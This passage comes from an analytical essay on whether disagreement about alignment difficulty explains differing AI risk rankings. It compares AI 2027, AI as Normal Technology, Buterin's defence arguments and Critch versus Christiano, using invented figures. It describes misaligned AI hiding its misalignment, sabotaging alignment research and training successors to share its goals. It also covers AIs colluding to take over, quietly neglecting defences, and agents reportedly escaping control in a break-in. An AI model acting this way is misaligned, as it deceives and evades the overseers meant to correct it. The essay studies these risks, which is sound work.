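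Even so, a high score for an alignment question would not confirm the single-crux hypothesis, because a question can score well even when two people already agree about alignment. The engineer and the historian both put *m* at 0.2, but AI takeover accounts for 71% of the engineer's takeover risk and 25% of the historian's, a gap of 46 points. Suppose they agree that a future test has a 62.5% chance of lowering *m* to 0.02 and a 37.5% chance of raising it to 0.5. The gap would be 14 points if *m* fell and 34 if it rose, so they should expect it to shrink to about 22. They would also agree, after either result, on which takeover was the greater risk, so the test would score very well.

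Researchers could guard against this by also asking each person for *m*, swapping the two answers and recalculating the rankings. If alignment difficulty explains the disagreement, the swap should remove most of it, but it would change nothing for the engineer and the historian.

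## AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology: agreement that alignment is unsolved, disagreement about speed

AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology, both published in April 2025, are long forecasts of how AI will change the world, and many readers saw them as opposites. That July, members of both groups spent two days at a workshop looking for strongly held disagreements about the next few years, and were surprised to find none. The two groups then wrote a joint statement that includes a point about alignment. They are a useful test of the single-crux hypothesis because they agree on that point but rank the sources of risk very differently.

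### The two forecasts

In *AI 2027* (2025), Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues describe a scenario in which a leading American company automates coding in early 2027 and uses its AI to speed up AI research. About a year later, it has superintelligence. China has stolen one of the company's models and is a few months behind. When the company's AI seems to be sabotaging alignment research, a committee of officials and executives has to decide whether to slow down.

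The story has two endings. In one, the company keeps racing, misaligned AI spreads through government and industry, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone with a bioweapon. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and aligns its AI, partly by luck. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland says the team also tried to write a good ending in which alignment takes more than a few months, but could not find one that seemed realistic. He adds that even the good ending may leave power highly concentrated.

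*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the world over decades. It distinguishes between inventing AI methods, turning them into products, and getting people to use the products. Each stage has its own speed limit. Electricity did little for productivity until nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, because factory owners had to redesign their factories around it. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could not safely put many more of them on the road until the existing ones drove well.

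### What both sides accept about alignment

In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement in Asterisk, both sides agree that nobody has solved alignment for current AI systems. They expect AI to remain misaligned, often in ways that tests don't detect. They therefore argue that people should treat every system as possibly misaligned and not give any system enough power to cause a catastrophe.

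Narayanan and Kapoor expect controls other than alignment, such as monitoring and limits on what a system can access, to help keep a misaligned AI in check. Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-author Thomas Larsen agree about weaker systems, but expect those controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. They think solving alignment is extremely important for "strong AGI", which can do virtually everything people can do, only faster and more cheaply.

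The two sides can agree that alignment is unsolved and still disagree about how hard it is. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception by AI "a mere engineering problem", and note that engineers can examine a system's internal workings to look for it. But they have little faith in alignment as a defence. They think training models to refuse harmful requests will always be unreliable, because a request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the email is for marketing or fraud. Kokotajlo is not at the pessimistic extreme either. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview from July 2026, he says people could probably solve alignment if they had enough time. The two sides don't fully agree, but they are much closer than Yudkowsky and Adelstein were.

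Narayanan and Kapoor describe a chain of events in which AI becomes more capable, gains power, and then escapes human control. The two papers differ most clearly on where to interrupt it. People who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone can stop very capable AI from gaining power, so they try to ensure that it won't use that power against humans. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop it from gaining the power. In the model, they rely on a low *t*, the chance that misaligned AI takes over, while *AI 2027* aims to lower *m*, the chance that the AI is misaligned.

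### How each side ranks the risks

Kokotajlo gave 80,000 Hours a ranking of the five main problems that superintelligence would create:

| Kokotajlo's order of concern | Risk source |
|---|---|
| 1. Loss of control over AI | Misalignment |
| 2. Concentration of power in a few companies or governments | Power concentration |
| 3. A third world war, as the balance of power swings | Structural risk |
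| 4. The loss of nearly all jobs, and of the political influence that comes with them | Structural risk |
| 5. Misuse by weak actors | Misuse |

He thinks misuse by weak actors is mostly manageable, except for bioweapons, where attackers may have the advantage. He considers loss of control more likely than not if the current race continues.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment "(by far) the most speculative" of the risks they discuss, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. They think that if AI is a normal technology, "systemic" risks such as inequality, job losses, mass surveillance, the decline of the free press and concentration of power are far more important than catastrophic ones. They consider these systemic harms unlikely to threaten humanity's existence, and they distrust numerical estimates of AI risk, so their implied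 ranking is by overall importance rather than worst possible outcome. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, which excludes one of the main routes to Kokotajlo's third problem.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a 2025 reply from the group behind *AI 2027*, objects that the systemic risks are speculative too, since nobody knows whether AI will strengthen or weaken social trust. This is a fair criticism of the label "speculative", but Narayanan and Kapoor also base their ranking on a separate expectation that AI will spread slowly.

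Both rankings put concentration of power above misuse, although Kokotajlo has in mind a few companies commanding armies of robots, while Narayanan and Kapoor are thinking of ordinary firms pursuing their own interests. The rankings differ most on misalignment.

### How speed changes the ranking

In a fast takeoff, AI does the research that produces better AI, so each improvement speeds up the next. This also puts AI in charge of training its successors. In the worse ending of *AI 2027*, the misaligned AI trains the next generation to share its goals.

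Kokotajlo gave 80,000 Hours several reasons why a few months would be too short to prevent this. A misaligned AI might hide its misalignment until it no longer needs to, so engineers can't simply test for the problem and fix it. On the way to superintelligence, companies might change the basic design of their AI more than once, and each change could introduce new faults. They might sometimes have to restart a training run. Safety measures also take time, and a company with a rival close behind may not want to take it.

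If AI spreads slowly, people will rely on it only after it has proved trustworthy. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it stole them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone let it make important decisions. Meanwhile, people could strengthen defences that don't depend on the AI behaving well, many of which would also work against human criminals. For example, email filters can block fraudulent messages whether a person or an AI wrote them, and companies that supply biological materials can screen orders.

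Regulators would have time to act too. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that Cruise, a self-driving car company with a worse safety record than its rival Waymo, fell behind partly because it lost its licence. Their example of regulation going badly is social media, where regulators acted slowly and it is hard to prove that a recommendation algorithm caused a particular social problem. Slow change therefore gives institutions time to deal with visible accidents and attacks, but helps less against gradual harms from AI that does what its owners want. This helps explain why such harms rank highest in their account.

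"AI as Normal Technology" also accepts that regulation might fail if AI spread too quickly for regulators to intervene. A fast takeoff could therefore make structural risks worse as well.

Narayanan and Kapoor use hospitals' bad experience with an AI tool for predicting sepsis to show why adoption is slow in high-stakes work. AI Futures Project replies that the least cautious users will determine how quickly people adopt AI, and cites a study that found 76% of doctors already using ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions. But many people can use AI without using it much. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, yet it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

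The argument depends less on hospitals than on AI companies, which have few barriers to using their own products. AI could take decades to spread through the economy while improving very quickly inside one company. In the Asterisk statement, Narayanan and Kapoor explain that they don't expect such rapid improvement because they think developers can only build strong AGI by learning from its use in the real world. *AI 2027* argues that automated research in a laboratory could be enough.

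### Does speed only matter because it makes alignment harder?

Most of Kokotajlo's reasons for fearing a fast takeoff are about having too little time to solve alignment. This fits the defender's reply that speed affects the ranking only by making alignment harder.

Cottier and Shah's *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* (2019) supports this reply. It diagrams the beliefs behind different views of alignment. The diagram includes two possibilities about speed, a sudden jump in ability before AI reaches human level and a sudden jump afterwards. Either would leave less opportunity to correct course. The diagram also includes the hopeful idea that an AI which tries to help its overseers will help them correct its remaining faults. Some supporters of this idea expect to work out the details by trial and error, which a sudden jump could make impossible.

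The diagram also includes a danger from slow change. Small problems could build up as people come to depend on AI, with each step too profitable to refuse. Someone who expects a slow takeoff therefore need not rank misalignment last.

However, Cottier and Shah set out to map disagreements about alignment. As one commenter noted, they left out misuse and structural risk, so their diagram can't show whether speed affects those risks in other ways. A later project, Modelling Transformative AI Risks, built on the diagram and gave takeoff speed its own section.

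The reply also depends on what "alignment difficulty" means. Suppose two people agree that alignment will take five years of research on average, but that nobody knows exactly how long. If the time needed follows an exponential distribution, the chance that alignment is still unsolved after *T* years is

e^(−*T*/5).

This chance is 82% if superintelligence arrives after one year and 2% if it arrives after twenty. The two people agree about how much work alignment needs, but the one who expects superintelligence next year will have a much higher *m*.

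The two people already agree about how much work alignment needs, so more research into that would not settle their disagreement, even if the defender counts lack of time as part of alignment difficulty. They would need evidence about how quickly AI can improve.

### What speed does to *t* and *h*

A fast takeoff can also raise *t* by leaving little time to build defences. AI Futures Project adds that defensive AI would not help if it were misaligned too. In the worse ending of *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese systems that are supposed to protect each country from the other make a deal between themselves. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has questioned the scenario's assumption that defenders could not keep up.

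A fast takeoff may also raise *h*, the chance of a human takeover if the AI is aligned. Lifland told AXRP that at some point in a fast takeoff, one group might be able to take over the world, and the future would then depend on what that group chose. In an earlier interview with Rodriguez, Kokotajlo described a world where a few companies each run a million copies of their best AIs, so around ten artificial minds could end up making almost every important decision. This would be an extreme concentration of power if those minds were aligned with their owners, and close to an AI takeover if they weren't.

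The table uses invented figures to show the effect of speed when two people agree that *m* is 30%:

| | *t* | *h* | AI takeover | Human takeover | Threshold for *m* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow change | 5% | 5% | 1.5% | 3.5% | 50% |
| Fast takeoff that mainly helps misaligned AI | 60% | 20% | 18% | 14% | 25% |
| Fast takeoff that also gives the leading group a large advantage | 60% | 50% | 18% | 35% | 45% |

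The first two rows have the same *m*, but the difference in speed reverses the ranking. In the last row, the fast takeoff makes both outcomes much more likely, but a human takeover still ranks first. So believing in a fast takeoff is not enough by itself to rank misalignment first.

If a fast takeoff raised *t* and *h* in the same proportion, the threshold would stay the same, and the defender would be right that speed affects the order of the two takeovers only through *m*. There is no obvious reason to expect *t* and *h* to rise in the same proportion.

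The model also leaves out the gradual harms that Narayanan and Kapoor rank highest. If change is slow, the two takeovers have a combined probability of only 5%, so those harms could more easily outweigh them.

### A plan to slow down

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes what the group thinks governments should do. In its scenario, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030, when it would otherwise have arrived, until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group argues in the plan that slowing down would reduce several dangers at once, including loss of control, concentrated power and massive job losses. The group's concern about speed therefore extends beyond alignment.

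Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that a slower pace would spread power. If companies stopped using AI to speed up their own research so dramatically, and published how they trained their models, other companies and countries would catch up.

His estimates for the plan also give some idea of how much speed matters to him. He thinks loss of control is more likely than not in the current race, but puts the chance of total catastrophe under the plan at about 15%, even though the underlying technical problem is the same in both cases. The comparison is rough because the outcomes differ and the plan includes much more than a delay. For example, each country could destroy the other's new data centres if the agreement collapsed. Much of the benefit also comes from more time to work on alignment, as the defender would expect.

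The plan also complicates the two sides' policy dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands because they fear this would concentrate power. They prefer to make society more resilient, partly by making AI widely available. Kokotajlo now also wants many companies and countries to have AI of similar ability, provided none races ahead to superintelligence.

### How the two positions have changed

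The authors of *AI 2027* now expect strong AGI somewhat later than they did when they published it. The Asterisk statement gives their median forecasts:

| | April 2025 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2028 | 2030 |
| Lifland | 2031 | 2035 |
| Larsen | 2031 | 2033 |

In July 2026, Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that his median estimate for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028. That milestone is different from strong AGI, so his estimate isn't directly comparable to the figures in the table.

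When powerful AI will arrive is also a different question from how quickly it will then improve. The split over misalignment in the 2026 summit survey was about arrival dates. Lifland's median estimate for the time between fully automated coding and superintelligence is two years, though he told AXRP there was about a one-in-five chance it would take ten years or more. He finds slow takeoffs plausible but less pressing, because people could deal with the problems later. Narayanan and Kapoor give a similar reason for not planning further ahead.

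Narayanan and Kapoor have kept to their view. They followed the essay with *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* in September 2025 and planned to finish a book on the subject in late 2026. But in the Asterisk statement, they accept that their view will have failed if developers build and deploy strong AGI within a decade. A commenter on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* reports that Narayanan would also change his assessment significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026. Both conditions are about how capable AI becomes and how soon, not about alignment.

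The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face fits poorly with Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that the risks of AI come mainly from deploying it, not from developing it. The agents that broke in were still being tested, without first having to prove themselves trustworthy in less important work. Kokotajlo considers the incident a real case of AI escaping control. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that it was a limited failure that engineers can learn from. Whether engineers will have time to learn from such failures depends on how quickly the next systems arrive.

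## Vitalik Buterin and AI 2027: whether defenders can keep up with attackers

Whether a misaligned AI could take over depends partly on how well everyone else can defend themselves. Vitalik Buterin thinks *AI 2027* underestimates the defenders. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he sets aside his own view that superhuman AI will arrive later than 2027 and the question of whether superintelligence is dangerous by default. He starts from the scenario's worse ending and argues that the AI's biological attack would probably go less smoothly than the scenario describes. In terms of the model, he argues for a lower chance that misaligned AI wins (*t*), which doesn't change the chance of misalignment (*m*).

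Buterin's main objection is that the leading AI in AI 2027 gains enormous powers while everyone else's ability to defend themselves stays roughly the same. Yet the scenario also includes cures for cancer and even ageing by 2029. If the strongest AI can turn forests and fields into factories and solar farms by 2030, he argues, the second-strongest should be able to equip buildings with sensors and air filters.

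Buterin therefore accepts that the leading AI is misaligned and extremely capable, but not that every other advanced AI is misaligned too. Much of his disagreement with AI 2027 is about this second assumption.

### Defences against disease, hacking and persuasion

Buterin expects defenses against a biological attack to include cleaner indoor air, tests that detect infection within hours, and ways to strengthen the immune system. He roughly estimates that these could cut the spread of an airborne disease by factors of 4, 3 and 1.5, which multiply to 18. An outbreak dies out if each infected person infects fewer than one other on average, so an 18-fold reduction would stop any disease that each person would otherwise pass to fewer than 18 others. Constant monitoring for unfamiliar viruses would also make it hard for a weapon to spread around the world unnoticed.

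Buterin still thinks a biological war with an AI would be extremely dangerous. But an AI that already holds a powerful position has a lot to lose, so a high chance that its attack would partly fail might deter it.

Buterin acknowledges that he is more optimistic about cybersecurity than most experts. If only attackers had a superintelligent bug finder, they would find many flaws in the short term, but if everyone had one, developers could find the flaws before releasing their software. He expects some bugs to remain in unimportant programs, where companies will prefer new features to better security, but not in the systems that keep people alive. If millions of superintelligent AIs couldn't make those systems secure, he argues, superintelligence would be less powerful than the scenario assumes. This argument does not address the worry that the AIs might not want to make them secure.

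The third danger is that an AI could persuade people not to defend themselves. Buterin proposes giving people AI that runs on their own devices and is loyal to them, so that they have an adviser almost as intelligent as the AI trying to manipulate them. Getting everyone to use it within a few years would be difficult, but he thinks it might be enough to protect the politicians, officials and programmers who make the most important decisions.

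The three defences depend on each other. Air filters and virus monitoring will not save many people if the AI can hack them everywhere or convince people not to install them. Buterin adds that local authorities, rather than a single AI, must control physical security. He thinks this may or may not happen, since governments might all come to depend on one supplier.

Buterin has promoted such technologies for several years under the name "d/acc", short for defensive acceleration. *d/acc* (2025), his earlier review of the programme, reports progress on open-source vaccines and growing recognition that healthy indoor air is valuable.

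### Why he doesn't want one group to get ahead

If defence is hopeless, the best plan may be to make sure the first superintelligence is benevolent, which is a reason to restrict access to advanced AI and help a well-meaning company win the race. Buterin thinks defence is hopeless only if one group gets far ahead of everyone else. If a single dominant AI turned out to be misaligned, people would also have no way to resist it.

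He therefore worries about American companies racing to beat China, and about hostility to models that anyone can download. He still wants to slow superintelligence down, possibly through a treaty on the most advanced hardware, and he supports alignment research. He considers "military-adjacent actors" the primary source of risk, but that leaves open whether they would seize power or lose control of their AI.

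How far ahead one group can get depends on how AI improves. Buterin explained in an earlier interview with 80,000 Hours that if every AI grows exponentially, their relative power stays the same, but if growth is faster than exponential, a small lead widens. As an example, suppose an AI with ability *x* improves at a rate of *x*². If it starts at *x*₀, its ability at time *s* is

*x*₀ / (1 − *x*₀*s*).

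An AI that starts at 1.1 is 10% ahead of one that starts at 1. Its lead grows to 83% by *s* = 0.8, and by *s* = 0.9 it is 11 times as capable. Buterin's worst case is a single breakthrough that lets its discoverer find all the other improvements before anyone else. His case for defence is therefore weakest in a very fast takeoff.

### The scenario authors' replies

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, answers that in the worse ending nobody learns how to make AI loyal to anyone until it is too late, so the second-strongest AI in Buterin's argument would be misaligned as well. Kokotajlo also imagines that the leading companies would have absorbed or crushed their rivals by 2028, so almost all the new technology would come from AIs working towards misaligned goals. He therefore sees no contradiction in a world that has both a cure for cancer and weak defences.

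Even a rival AI that is aligned might arrive too late to help defenders. Kokotajlo thinks a six-month lead would probably be too large for them to overcome. He would be more hopeful if several companies stayed within three months of the leader, but he expects the extra work of aligning an AI to delay a company by more than that. Even if better defences prevented a quick, total victory, the defenders might still lose. If France protected its power grid from hacking, for example, it would still have to face an army of robots built by the world's two largest economies.

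Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies AI takeovers, doubts that six months would matter so much, since both an AI takeover and building defences on a large scale could take years. He also thinks people might notice if an AI held back on defence. They could ask human experts for the 50 most promising projects, compare them with the AI's list, and be suspicious if it had missed a good idea. Kokotajlo expects the AI to fund plenty of impressive projects while neglecting the few that could stop it, and thinks people would disagree about whether this was evidence of bad intentions.

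Mowshowitz, in *AI #125* (2025), thinks many of these disagreements depend on whether AIs slightly behind the leader would be trustworthy. He also doubts that biology will favour defence, and points out that an attacker can choose a method people have not prepared for.

Kokotajlo does share Buterin's worry about building a single dominant AI, and agrees that hostility to open models becomes riskier if defence is feasible. He wants international coordination because he thinks it could work even if attack generally beats defence. The later *AI 2040* plan includes a ban on open models, but in *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, one of the plan's makers says it would still work reasonably well without the ban.

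### Two effects on the ranking

The offense-defense balance compares the cost of an attack with the cost of stopping it. In an example from *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1*, invading half of a mountainous country costs three times as much as defending it, a ratio of 3:1, which favours defence. Invading the whole country might lower the ratio to 1:1, because the defenders have to spread out.

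When attacking is easy, a small group with a capable AI can do more harm, and so can a misaligned AI, so misuse and AI takeover both become more likely. Both become less likely when defending is easy, and power concentration can then move up the ranking of risks without becoming more probable.

The balance between attack and defence also changes the effects of restricting access to AI. Restrictions keep dangerous tools from terrorists, but leave fewer people in control of the most powerful systems. The table uses invented figures for two people who agree that *m* is 20%. One thinks attackers have the advantage and puts *t* at 50%, while the other thinks defenders do and puts *t* at 10%. Both put *h*, the chance of a human takeover if the AI is aligned, at 5% with wide access and 10% with restricted access.

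| | Misuse | AI takeover | Human takeover | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack has the advantage, wide access | 15% | 10% | 4% | 29% |
| Attack has the advantage, restricted access | 3% | 10% | 8% | 21% |
| Defence has the advantage, wide access | 2% | 2% | 4% | 8% |
| Defence has the advantage, restricted access | 1% | 2% | 8% | 11% |

Restricting access makes the first person's world safer and the second person's more dangerous. The first ranks either misuse or AI takeover highest, depending on whether access is restricted, and the second ranks human takeover highest in both cases. Since they have the same *m*, their rankings differ because of the offense-defense balance, not their views of alignment.

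The figures leave out two effects. Buterin would expect restrictions to raise *t*, because fewer people would have AI to defend themselves with. Strong defences might also lower *h*, since a would-be dictator is an attacker too, but they would help much less against a leader who already controlled the police and the army.

### Software and biology may differ

In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, assesses different kinds of attack separately. He judges that cybersecurity is "probably defense-dominated". Much software is insecure because companies would rather pay for new features than for security, and because hospitals and city halls can't afford staff to install every update. AI can make both writing secure software and installing updates much cheaper. Barak accepts that attackers may adopt AI sooner and could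 have the advantage for a while, but he thinks helping defenders get AI is at least as important as keeping it from attackers.

He is less sure about biology. An attacker needs materials and equipment as well as information, but many people may be able to get the materials and equipment for a biological weapon. Defenders can prepare by detecting new viruses early, developing vaccines quickly and screening DNA orders. Barak sees AI models' refusals to help as a way to gain time for this work, because he doesn't expect anyone to be able to block access to the information forever.

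Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is more pessimistic about biology. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he argues that attackers have an advantage because a disease spreads by itself, while defenders have to organize testing, vaccination and treatment for huge numbers of people. Much of the damage would happen before they could respond. He supports the same kinds of defence as Buterin, including cleaner air, but expects only limited help from them for now. A 2025 report from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, also concluded that biology currently favours attackers, according to *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*.

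Amodei is closer to Barak on cyberattacks. He expects AI-led attacks to become a serious and unprecedented threat, but thinks there is some hope that defence can keep up if people invest in it.

Someone could therefore agree with Barak about software and Amodei about biology, and want wide access to AI for finding bugs but strict limits on AI that can help with virology. Despite his view of biology, Amodei thinks people should probably worry substantially more about governments and other powerful groups using AI to seize or keep power than about small groups misusing it.

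Defences can also have side effects. *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1* imagines a country that builds walls against one neighbour. The walls make a contagious disease less likely to spread back out, so it becomes safer for another neighbour to attack the country with one. Buterin's air filters could pose a similar problem if one country had them and its rivals didn't. The risk of catching the disease wouldn't deter a misaligned AI, with or without the filters.

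### Evidence from cybersecurity

Software provides some evidence about what happens when defenders get better AI. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of large American firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, which was much better than public models at finding software flaws. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) compared these firms with technology firms in China and Russia, which could not use the model. The firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed and took no longer than before to fix them.

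Publishing a flaw can help attackers, but Mosk found no sign that they used the additional published flaws. The share of flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds, from 1.4%, while the number they exploited did not change. This is evidence that defenders found many flaws before attackers did, not that attacks became rarer. Mosk could not see whether users installed the fixes.

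The results support Buterin's belief that AI can help defenders a great deal. They support wide access less clearly, because the defenders in the study had a powerful model that attackers lacked. But restricting the model also left excluded firms behind. Independent researchers, who also lacked the model, moved much of their effort from the software of firms that had it to other companies' products, which may have narrowed the gap.

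The case for defence also depends on how far the second-best AI trails the best. In July 2026, British and American government testers compared Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model that anyone can download, with the strongest closed American models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed a simulated cyberattack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary users would not have had the same abilities.

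Other studies find no fixed advantage for either side. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) describes contests in which AI agents attacked and defended computer systems. When defenders also had to keep their systems running, their success rate was not statistically significantly different from the rate at which attackers gained initial access. *Tipping the Scales* (2025) concludes that the advantage will vary between tools and that decisions about developing and deploying AI can influence it.

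### Do defenders need aligned AI?

A supporter of the single-crux hypothesis can reply that the balance depends on alignment, because defenders need AI they can trust. Buterin's personal adviser clearly depends on alignment, since it would be worse than useless if it secretly worked for the manipulator. This matters less for an air filter, which people can already build without advanced AI. However, the researcher Abram Demski points out in the discussion of Kokotajlo's post that if misaligned AIs develop the new defences, they could supply poor versions of the ones that would stop them.

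Even defence against human attackers benefits from reliable AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that defenders find it hard to adopt AI in critical sectors because there are no standard ways to check its quality, a constraint attackers don't face. Better alignment could therefore help defenders more than attackers, reducing the risk of misuse as well as AI takeover.

But how hard alignment is doesn't determine whether defenders will have aligned AI. Suppose five companies each build a superintelligence, and each has a 50% chance of being misaligned. If the failures are independent and the leader's AI is misaligned, the chance that the other four are all misaligned is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If all five companies use the same flawed method, the chance is 100%. So two people can agree on the 50% and still disagree about whether anyone will have an aligned AI to defend them.

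Amodei expects failures in different AIs to be correlated, because companies use similar training methods and many systems may be based on a few models. He also warns that even if most AIs were aligned, a few misaligned ones might do great damage with technologies that favour attack. Even someone who is fairly optimistic about alignment therefore has a reason to doubt that many competing AIs would protect people.

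Defenders may not need fully aligned AI, though. Barak thinks current models show "bounded misalignment", meaning they may misunderstand a task or cheat at it, but don't secretly pursue an unrelated long-term goal. One such model can usefully monitor another because the two will not conspire. He accepts that this might change as models become more capable.

Lukas Finnveden, another participant in the discussion of Kokotajlo's post, fears that several misaligned superintelligences might cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide what they gained. Davidson asks why one of them wouldn't instead make a deal with humans and expose the others, since humans could use courts and contracts to make their promises credible. Finnveden replies that humans probably wouldn't offer enough and might be unable to tell which AI was honest. They disagree about how misaligned AIs would behave, not about how hard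 alignment is.

Barak and Amodei have roughly similar views of alignment but different views of biological defence. Amodei is optimistic that better training, tools for looking inside models, monitoring and laws can deal with misaligned AI. Barak is optimistic that misalignment can shrink as AI improves, given enough investment and good execution. Neither is certain, and their views of alignment may differ in ways that these statements don't reveal. Amodei concludes that biology favours attackers, while Barak is unsure. Their reasons concern how diseases spread and how quickly people can respond, and solving alignment would not settle either question.

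## Andrew Critch and Paul Christiano: what happens if alignment is solved

Andrew Critch and Paul Christiano disagree about what would happen if people solved alignment. Critch, an AI researcher who co-founded a company that uses AI in healthcare, thinks people would probably still die out, because they would gradually hand the economy over to AI that does what its owners ask. Christiano, who founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, thinks that AI that really served its owners would prevent most disasters of this kind. If Critch is right, someone could be very optimistic about alignment and still expect a catastrophe from structural risk.

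### Three sets of estimates

In 2024, Critch estimated an 85% chance that humanity will not survive the development of AI. He assigned 35% to people losing control of one of the first few AGI systems in a way that leads to extinction. He assigned the other 50% to a slower process, in which people survive the arrival of AGI but gradually cede control of the Earth to it, then die from pollution, a shortage of resources, war, or all three. He expected most of the first risk to fall before 2030 and most of the second between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050.

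Christiano published his estimates in 2023. They mostly cover the ten years after someone builds AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete.

| What happens | Christiano's estimate |
|---|---|
| AI systems that humans built take over | 15% |
| Those systems don't take over, but smarter AI that they build does | 7% |
| No AI takeover, but most people die, for example in a more destructive war | 9% |
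| Humanity irreversibly damages its future in some other way, such as a permanent dystopia | 15% |
| Total | 46% |

He called these best guesses that changed from day to day, and said that only the first was related to his work.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, gave a third estimate in 2026 while discussing that year's summit survey. He put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35% and said this risk was the main reason he expected huge numbers of deaths in that time.

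### Are they estimating the same things?

Critch and Shlegeris both wrote 35%, but Critch's figure is for extinction, while Shlegeris's is for a takeover. Shlegeris mostly agrees with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt, who expects a takeover to kill about half of all people on average and gives it a 25% chance of causing extinction within 300 years. Multiplying Shlegeris's 35% by that 25% would put his overall chance of extinction from a takeover at about 9%.

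Shlegeris and Critch also consider different periods. Shlegeris was writing about the decade to 2036, which ends before Critch's slower process would have killed everyone. When a reader asked about extinction within a decade, Critch agreed that if everyone were dead by 2035, loss of control would be the most likely cause. The two might therefore rank the risks the same way for the next ten years, even though Critch ranks gradual replacement first over 25 years.

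Christiano's categories partly overlap with Critch's. Christiano counts an outcome as an AI takeover if AI systems govern the world and neither share human values nor care much about helping people, whether or not anyone dies. A slow handover of the economy could end that way, so he might count part of Critch's 50% as takeover. Critch counts only extinction, so his figures leave out an outcome that *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes, in which people remain numerous and prosperous but lose their influence over civilization and any realistic way to regain it.

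Christiano's own ranking depends on the measure. He gave an 11% chance that most people die because of an AI takeover and a 9% chance that they die for other reasons, so takeover ranks first by mass deaths. For all irreversible failures, he gave takeover 22% and everything else 24%.

With these caveats, we can use the figures for a rough version of the swap test suggested earlier. On Critch's numbers, if humanity avoids losing control of early AGI, it still has a 77% chance of extinction (50 ÷ 65). On Christiano's, if humanity avoids an AI takeover, it has a 31% chance of some other irreversible disaster (24 ÷ 78). The table keeps those two percentages fixed and swaps Critch's and Christiano's estimates of the chance of losing control.

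| | Loss of control or AI takeover | Other disasters | Other disasters as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critch | 35% | 50% | 59% |
| Christiano | 22% | 24% | 52% |
| Critch with Christiano's 22% | 22% | 60% | 73% |
| Christiano with Critch's 35% | 35% | 20% | 36% |

Exchanging Critch's and Christiano's beliefs about AI takeover moves their shares further apart. If those beliefs explained the difference between them, the exchange would swap their shares. Critch is more pessimistic than Christiano about losing control, but he still ranks it second.

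Critch's earlier estimates support the same conclusion. In 2021 he estimated at least a 10% chance of extinction from a race between cultures that each gave up more and more control of their technology, and at most about a 3% chance of a single AI taking over the world. By 2024 he was far more worried about losing control, though he had also defined it more broadly. He still ranked competition as the greater risk.

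A commenter on Christiano's estimates is a closer match for him. The commenter put the chance of an AI takeover at 24%, close to Christiano's 22%, but gave only about 7% to other existential disasters, all of them from misuse. Another 33% went to futures that fit none of the commenter's categories. The commenter saw the world as very robust, so that derailing it would take active effort. Christiano answered that it is reasonably robust against extinction, but not against takeover or other failures, because no outside feedback keeps civilization on track. So although they nearly agree on the chance of takeover, they disagree about how fragile the world is in other ways.

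This is still not quite a match on alignment difficulty, because Christiano's figure also depends on how hard people try to prevent a takeover. He put the chance of humans building AI that takes over at about 50% if nobody tried and at 15% with realistic efforts.

### How the economy could stop needing people

Critch's argument starts from AI that can do every job. A mine run entirely by AI can sell metal to a factory run entirely by AI, which can sell machinery back to the mine. Once enough industries trade like this, they form an economy that doesn't need people as workers or customers. Healthcare, farming, education and entertainment serve people and are of little use to machines, so they lose ground in a contest for growth. Eventually the machine economy uses up or ruins things that people need but it doesn't.

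He expects this to happen partly because between 1% and 10% of humanity, he predicts, will tolerate it. He predicts that the change will make these people richer and more powerful until they too are replaced. Some of them think humanity doesn't deserve to survive, and others regard AI as a worthy successor. Making AI obedient would not help, because it would obey these people too.

After talking to hundreds of colleagues, Critch thinks more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, are comfortable with causing human extinction in pursuit of other goals. But what people say in conversation is weak evidence of what they would do, and people who object to extinction would have a very strong reason to stop these developers. The argument therefore works only if something would prevent that majority from acting.

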